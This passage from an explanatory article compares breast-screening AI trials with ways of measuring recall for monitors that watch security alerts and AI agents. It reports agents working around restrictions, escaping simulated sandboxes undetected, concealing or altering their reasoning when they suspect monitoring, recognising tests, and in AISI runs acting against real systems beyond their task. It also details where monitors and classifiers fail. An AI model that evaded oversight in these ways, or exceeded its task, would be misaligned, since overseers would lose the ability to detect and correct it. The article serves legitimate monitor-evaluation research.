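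The AI in Córdoba had a net false omission rate, as Bernstein and colleagues define it, of 11/19,917, or 0.06%. Mirai's was 0.14% at a similar caseload reduction. The AI in Córdoba ruled out 6% of the cancers that standard reading found, compared with 14% for Mirai. The comparison is rough because the women and the standard of reading differed, but it shows that the share of cancers missed through rule-out varies with the AI. The extra cancers detected in the remaining examinations also more than made up for those missed, as the adjustment assumes can happen.

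The trial could not measure interval cancers for each process. When only one process found a cancer, the woman was still treated, so nobody could see whether the cancer would have caused symptoms before her next screen. The AI process found 35% more in situ cancers but only 10% more invasive ones, so overdiagnosis may explain part of its advantage. The 252 cancers also exclude any that both processes missed. The results justify a randomised trial of unread scans with interval cancers as the main outcome.

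### Running such a trial outside medicine

A security company or an AI company could copy MASAI's design if it had suitable units to assign at random. One woman's cancer does not appear on another woman's mammogram, but one attack can set off alerts on many machines. If a security centre assigned alerts individually, those from a single attack could be split between the two groups, and analysts in one group might discover an attack whose alerts the AI had closed in the other. A company that monitors many customers could assign whole customers instead, and an AI company could assign complete agent runs.

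Missed cases would also have to be equally likely to be found in both groups. In breast screening trials, a woman with a lump sees a doctor whichever group she is in. But a security team that saves time with AI may use it to hunt for intruders, find more of the attacks it missed, and so appear to miss more. To prevent this, someone who doesn't know which group used AI would have to search both equally hard for missed attacks.

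If the old and new methods are equally good, a trial needs about 470 known misses in each group for an 80% chance of passing a test with a 20% margin. Analysts using tool A miss 46 attacks in every 100, so a centre with 100 attacks a month would need 20 months if every miss came to light, and almost seven years if only a quarter did. Few products would stay unchanged for that long. MASAI took almost five years from enrolling its first women in April 2021 to publishing its main result in January 2026, but radiology has software versions that last for years.

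Planted attacks would allow a shorter trial, because the team would know about every miss. If both methods have tool B's team recall of 86%, about 190 planted attacks in each group would give an 80% chance of showing that the new method's recall is at most ten points lower. The result would apply only to attacks like the planted ones.

The existing process has to be good enough to serve as a standard for a new tool. Double reading catches about three-quarters of the cancers that surface within two years, but a security team that opens a third of its incidents might catch only 30 attacks in 100. A 20% margin on the 70 it misses would allow a new tool to miss 84. Such a team should set a minimum recall as well as a margin.

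A paired trial like the one in Córdoba would be easier to start. For a few weeks, analysts would work through a random share of the alerts without seeing the AI's verdicts, and the team would then count the attacks that only the analysts or only the AI had caught. This would take extra reading and would not reveal attacks that both missed, but it would show directly which real attacks had alerts that the AI would have closed. The team should also check that the AI received every alert. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a software timeout kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those in the study, from reaching the AI.

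## Testing monitors that watch AI agents

AI companies have few confirmed cases on which to test their monitors, unlike breast screening programmes, so they rely mostly on invented cases and on real ones that employees happened to notice. A monitor's measured recall can vary greatly depending on which cases the test uses.

### What a monitor sees and what a flag does

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) of the University of Oxford define a monitor by three choices: which parts of a transcript it reads, when it gives a score, and how it arrives at that score. They compare monitors that read only the agent's latest message with monitors that read the whole conversation so far. The second kind has more evidence but costs more to run. In a conversation of 72 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads everything at each new message reads the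 equivalent of 2,628 messages instead of 72.

Giving a monitor more to read does not always improve detection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier in auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action. Adding the explanations and results back made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A version that read only the commands missed the fewest risky actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

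This classifier scores an action before it happens. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent retry once and takes no human time. Other monitors, such as the one OpenAI uses for its internal coding agents, send flagged transcripts to people, so each false alarm takes up some of the reviewers' limited time.

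AI control researchers look for ways to use AI models safely even if the models might work against their developers. They score monitors by how much harm the monitors detect within a fixed audit budget.

### Whether a monitor flags and when it flags

The Oxford benchmark, released in October 2026, contains about 6,200 transcripts and tests 17 monitor configurations on two kinds of misuse. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it.

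For each harmful transcript, Pramod and colleagues mark a "harm window". It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, a user leads an agent through a password theft. The agent drafts a fake email from the IT department at message 14, but the window opens at message 25, when the agent starts to send it. The window closes at message 68, when the agent sends the stolen data to the attacker.

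Suppose three monitors first flag this transcript at messages 1, 32 and 71. Ordinary recall counts all three as successes. The Oxford timing measure gives credit only to the second, because the first flag came before the agent had done anything wrong and the third came after the data had gone. Recall is then the sum of three shares:

recall = flagged early + flagged in the window + flagged late.

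The table shows four of the monitors, all running on the same small Google model. Each could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: recall | Decomposition: first flag in window | Injection: recall | Injection: first flag in window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Latest message, for the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation, for the purpose of the tasks | 96% | 17% | over the limit | – |
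| Whole conversation, for the agent's action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations picked from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The second monitor has the highest recall on decomposition attacks and the worst timing. It flagged 96 in every 100 harmful transcripts, but at most 17 of its first flags fell inside the window. The timing figures are also somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold after seeing the results. Setting the threshold beforehand lowered the decomposition figures by about 12 points on average.

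Nearly all the mistimed flags were early. This is less serious than flagging late, which lets the harm happen, because an early flag on a harmful conversation still stops it or brings it to a reviewer. The early flags often fell on preparatory steps, and only one of the 21 that the researchers inspected came before any harmful content. The second monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. Counting flags up to four messages early as on time raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 points. The exact start of the window is also uncertain, because AI raters chose it and two of them picked the same message in only 67.5% of 40 transcripts.

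Early flags do have a drawback when the agent would have refused anyway. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful transcripts and changed them so that the agent declines at the first harmful step. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. Whether such a flag is a false alarm depends on what the team is looking for, as with failed attacks on a computer network. The flags would help a team find users who attempt misuse, but a team that wants to stop harmful actions would be interrupting an agent that was behaving well.

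The 10% limit is high when people have to review the flags. If one transcript in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor with 94% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would flag about 100 harmless transcripts for every harmful one. The benchmark is also synthetic, apart from its starting material. One model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools they used, so the recall figures are better for comparing monitors than for predicting what any of them would catch in a company.

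### When harmless transcripts share the top score

One monitor in the table could not meet the 10% false-positive limit on injection attacks at any threshold that still flagged transcripts. The monitors score each message from 1 to 10 and flag a transcript if its highest score reaches the threshold. Suppose 150 of 1,000 harmless transcripts reach 10. A threshold of 10 flags all 150, so the false-positive rate is 15%. Lower thresholds flag at least as many, and a higher one flags nothing.

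A monitor can't catch anything at a false-positive rate below the share of harmless items that get its top score. For the monitor in the table, that share was 63%. The harmless transcripts in that part of the benchmark contained the same kind of malicious instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent ignored them and did what the user had asked. A monitor that judged the content of the conversation gave high scores to both. Its AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance, compared with 0.985 for the monitor that read the same conversation and judged the agent's action.

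A team can stay within the limit by reading only some of the tied transcripts. In the example with 150, reading a random two-thirds of them lowers the false-positive rate to 10%. But if 90% of the harmful transcripts also score 10, recall falls from 90% to 60%, because the team skips a third of those too. Averaging several scores for each message (the researchers used five) breaks ties only when the scores differ. If a monitor gives the tied items the same score every time, the team needs a second check to distinguish them.

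### OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, then a version of GPT-5.4, covered 99.9% of the agents' traffic. It read everything the agents saw and did, including their written reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious flags within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every case employees had reported independently, as well as others nobody had reported.

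The comparison tests the monitor, because a reported case without a flag would have exposed a weakness. It does not estimate recall, though, because employees report what they notice, and conspicuous behaviour is probably easier for a monitor to detect too. Suppose agents misbehave 200 times, 40 times conspicuously and 160 times subtly, and employees report 20 of the conspicuous cases. If the monitor flags all 40 conspicuous cases and 40 of the subtle ones, its recall is 40%. Capture–recapture, which would estimate the total number of cases from the overlap between flags and reports, would put recall at 100% because the monitor flagged every reported case.

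The number of reports also matters. Even if employees reported a random sample of all misbehaviour, a monitor that flagged all 20 of 20 reported cases could still be missing as much as 14% of misbehaviour. The monitor's additional flags show that employees overlook some cases, but they provide little evidence of what the monitor overlooks.

The reports also cannot show how well the monitor would catch sabotage or scheming (an agent secretly pursuing its own goals), the behaviour that worries safety researchers most. OpenAI had found agents working around restrictions to complete their tasks, but no sabotage or scheming. A monitor could catch every agent that takes a forbidden shortcut and still miss one that deliberately hides what it is doing.

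The 99.9% is coverage, the share of traffic that the monitor reads, and a monitor can read all the traffic and still miss most of the problems in it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test separately whether monitors cover all internal use, whether they would detect an agent running out of control, and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted, since companies often build them from their own models. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a pilot of such evaluations with OpenAI, so outsiders may eventually measure what the comparison with employees' reports could not.

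### Why miss rates for one classifier range from 6% to 81%

Anthropic published error rates for its auto mode classifier in March 2026. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It allowed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real behaviour. But the sample has only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It consists of actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so, like OpenAI's comparison, it leaves out whatever nobody noticed.

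The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast and outputs only yes or no, so its flags can't be ranked. The second, which accounts for more than half of the misses, reasons about each flagged action and decides whether to keep it blocked.

| | Safe actions blocked | Risky actions allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks per 10,000 safe actions. But for every 100 risky actions, it lets through about ten that the first stage would have stopped. After a needless block, the agent normally only has to retry, so a user who leaves an agent running overnight near important data might prefer the first stage alone. Other users would find it tiresome to have one safe action in 12 interrupted, and many might switch the protection off.

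In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

An independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*, focused on this weakness. They wrote 128 requests for server and software maintenance in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. The agent's work on these requests included 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the risky actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

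Auto mode misses some risky actions because its classifier never checks them. It lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without consulting the classifier, because the user can review those edits later. Ji and colleagues counted an edit as risky if it went beyond what the user had authorised. Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier. The published rates imply that these included about 36% of the risky actions, so auto mode would have missed that share in this test even with a perfect classifier.

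Among the 160 actions that the classifier judged, it blocked 29.7% of the risky ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so on these requests a block gave no sign that an action was risky. The classifier may be unable to handle ambiguous permission, which would fit Anthropic's account of its misses. It may also be applying a different standard from the benchmark's. Two careful people could disagree about whether a vague request covers a particular deletion, and each disagreement with the benchmark counts as an error by the classifier.

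Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Both figures can be right, and the miss rate in ordinary use depends on how often permission is ambiguous. If a tenth of risky actions resembled those in the independent test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the classifier would miss 23%. If half did, it would miss 49%.

Later tests gave other figures again.

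| Test of auto mode | Risky actions allowed |
|---|---:|
| Artificial data leaks, March 2026 | 5.7% |
| Real actions that someone noticed, March 2026 | 17% |
| Ambiguous maintenance requests, April 2026 | 81% |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, August 2026 | 11% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, before and after improvements, August 2026 | 12%, then 7% |

Apollo gave Anthropic some of its attacks and withheld others. Anthropic's improved classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed, which suggests that it did more than memorise examples. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. The August figures are for a newer classifier than the other figures, so the table mixes changes in the classifier with changes in the test.

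The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested one monitor against attacks it had generated in different ways. Its paper *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how they were generated. A company could truthfully publish either number. AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that artificial attacks represent what agents would do in real use, so a miss rate means little without a description of the test set.

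### Recall measured on an earlier model

Stored attacks are a quick way to test a new monitor, but they are less useful when the monitored agent changes, because they test the monitor only on the old agent's behaviour. AI companies release new models every few months, and a new model may leave less evidence for a monitor to find.

AISI, which tests models before their release, uses "monitorability" to mean the extent to which monitors can catch a system. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors do this are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

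One of these properties is that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor something to read. The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives the institute's figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI had tested solved problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this is still hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

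AISI also instructed models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version released to AISI for the tests had its safeguards switched off, but it still refused to try in 64% of runs. With those refusals included, about 16% of runs ended in an undetected escape.

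The 45% is the share of all escape attempts, including failed ones, that succeeded undetected, so it depends on the agent's ability as well as the monitor's miss rate. Suppose a monitor catches half of all successful escapes. If an older model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts and a newer one in 90, undetected escapes rise from 15 to 45 even though the monitor's recall stays at 50%. The rise that AISI found could therefore come from more capable agents, a less effective monitor or both, and any of these would be bad news for someone worried about undetected escapes.

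One monitor in OpenAI's own tests read only the agent's inputs and written reasoning. When OpenAI told the models to evade monitoring, this monitor's recall was nearly 100% on the previous model and below 11% on GPT-6 Astra, according to Forkast. Under those conditions, a company that assumed the earlier model's recall still applied would have overestimated it by about 90 percentage points.

Those conditions were extreme. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitors. It also says that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as also finding lower monitorability in its standard tests.

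A safer agent can partly make up for a weaker monitor, because the number of missed violations is the number of violations multiplied by the monitor's miss rate. If an old model commits 100 violations in a million runs and the monitor catches 95% of them, five go unnoticed. If a new model commits only 40 in the same number of runs and the monitor catches 60%, 16 go unnoticed. A company needs to know both how many violations the new model commits and what share of them the monitor misses. Monitoring alone can't provide the number of violations, because the monitor counts only those it catches.

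AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. The monitor in its sandbox tests caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the AI testing organisation METR, suggests using such measurements to decide how much and what kind of monitoring an agent needs. That works only if evaluators repeat the measurements on each new agent's own transcripts and report them separately for monitors that read actions and monitors that read reasoning.

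### Few real cases and an agent that may recognise a test

The MASAI trial could compare two ways of reading mammograms because doctors diagnosed 775 cancers among the women in it. Anthropic's March evaluation had only 52 real cases, and none involved an agent with harmful aims. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a serious incident in the institute's own work. In a small number of runs, agents with internet access went beyond their task and acted against real systems. AISI paused its riskiest tests and added monitoring of tests as they run. Such incidents are good material for test cases, but a handful is too few to establish a monitor's recall.

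An agent's behaviour can change with what it infers about its situation, whereas a tumour looks the same whether or not anyone is studying the radiologist. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The Stack reports that GPT-6 Astra, when told that a monitor is present, can alter its written reasoning in ways that reduce detection, even without an instruction to evade the monitor.

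An agent's suspicion that it is being tested or monitored can distort a measurement in either direction. If the agent behaves well whenever it suspects a test, it produces few harmful actions, and the evaluator has few cases for measuring recall. If it writes down less of its reasoning when it suspects a monitor, the measured recall may be lower than in ordinary use. Computer security has a similar problem, since human intruders also know that security teams are watching. Testing is harder with AI agents because developers often need the monitored model itself to supply the test cases.

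Planting recorded transcripts avoids part of this problem, because no agent is running that could react to the test. But somebody has to write or generate the transcripts, and the choice of method could change the miss rate as much as it did in AISI's experiment. Reporting separate miss rates for several sets of planted transcripts, each made in a different way, would at least show how much the rate varies.

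Unlike a screening clinic, which cannot repeat a woman's screening under identical conditions, an AI company can run the same agent on the same task hundreds of times and keep every transcript. When a better monitor becomes available, the company can run it on old transcripts that an earlier monitor did not flag. Any harmful action it finds, once a person has confirmed it, is a case the earlier monitor missed. These cases exclude anything both monitors miss, but they come from agents doing ordinary work, which few of today's test cases do.
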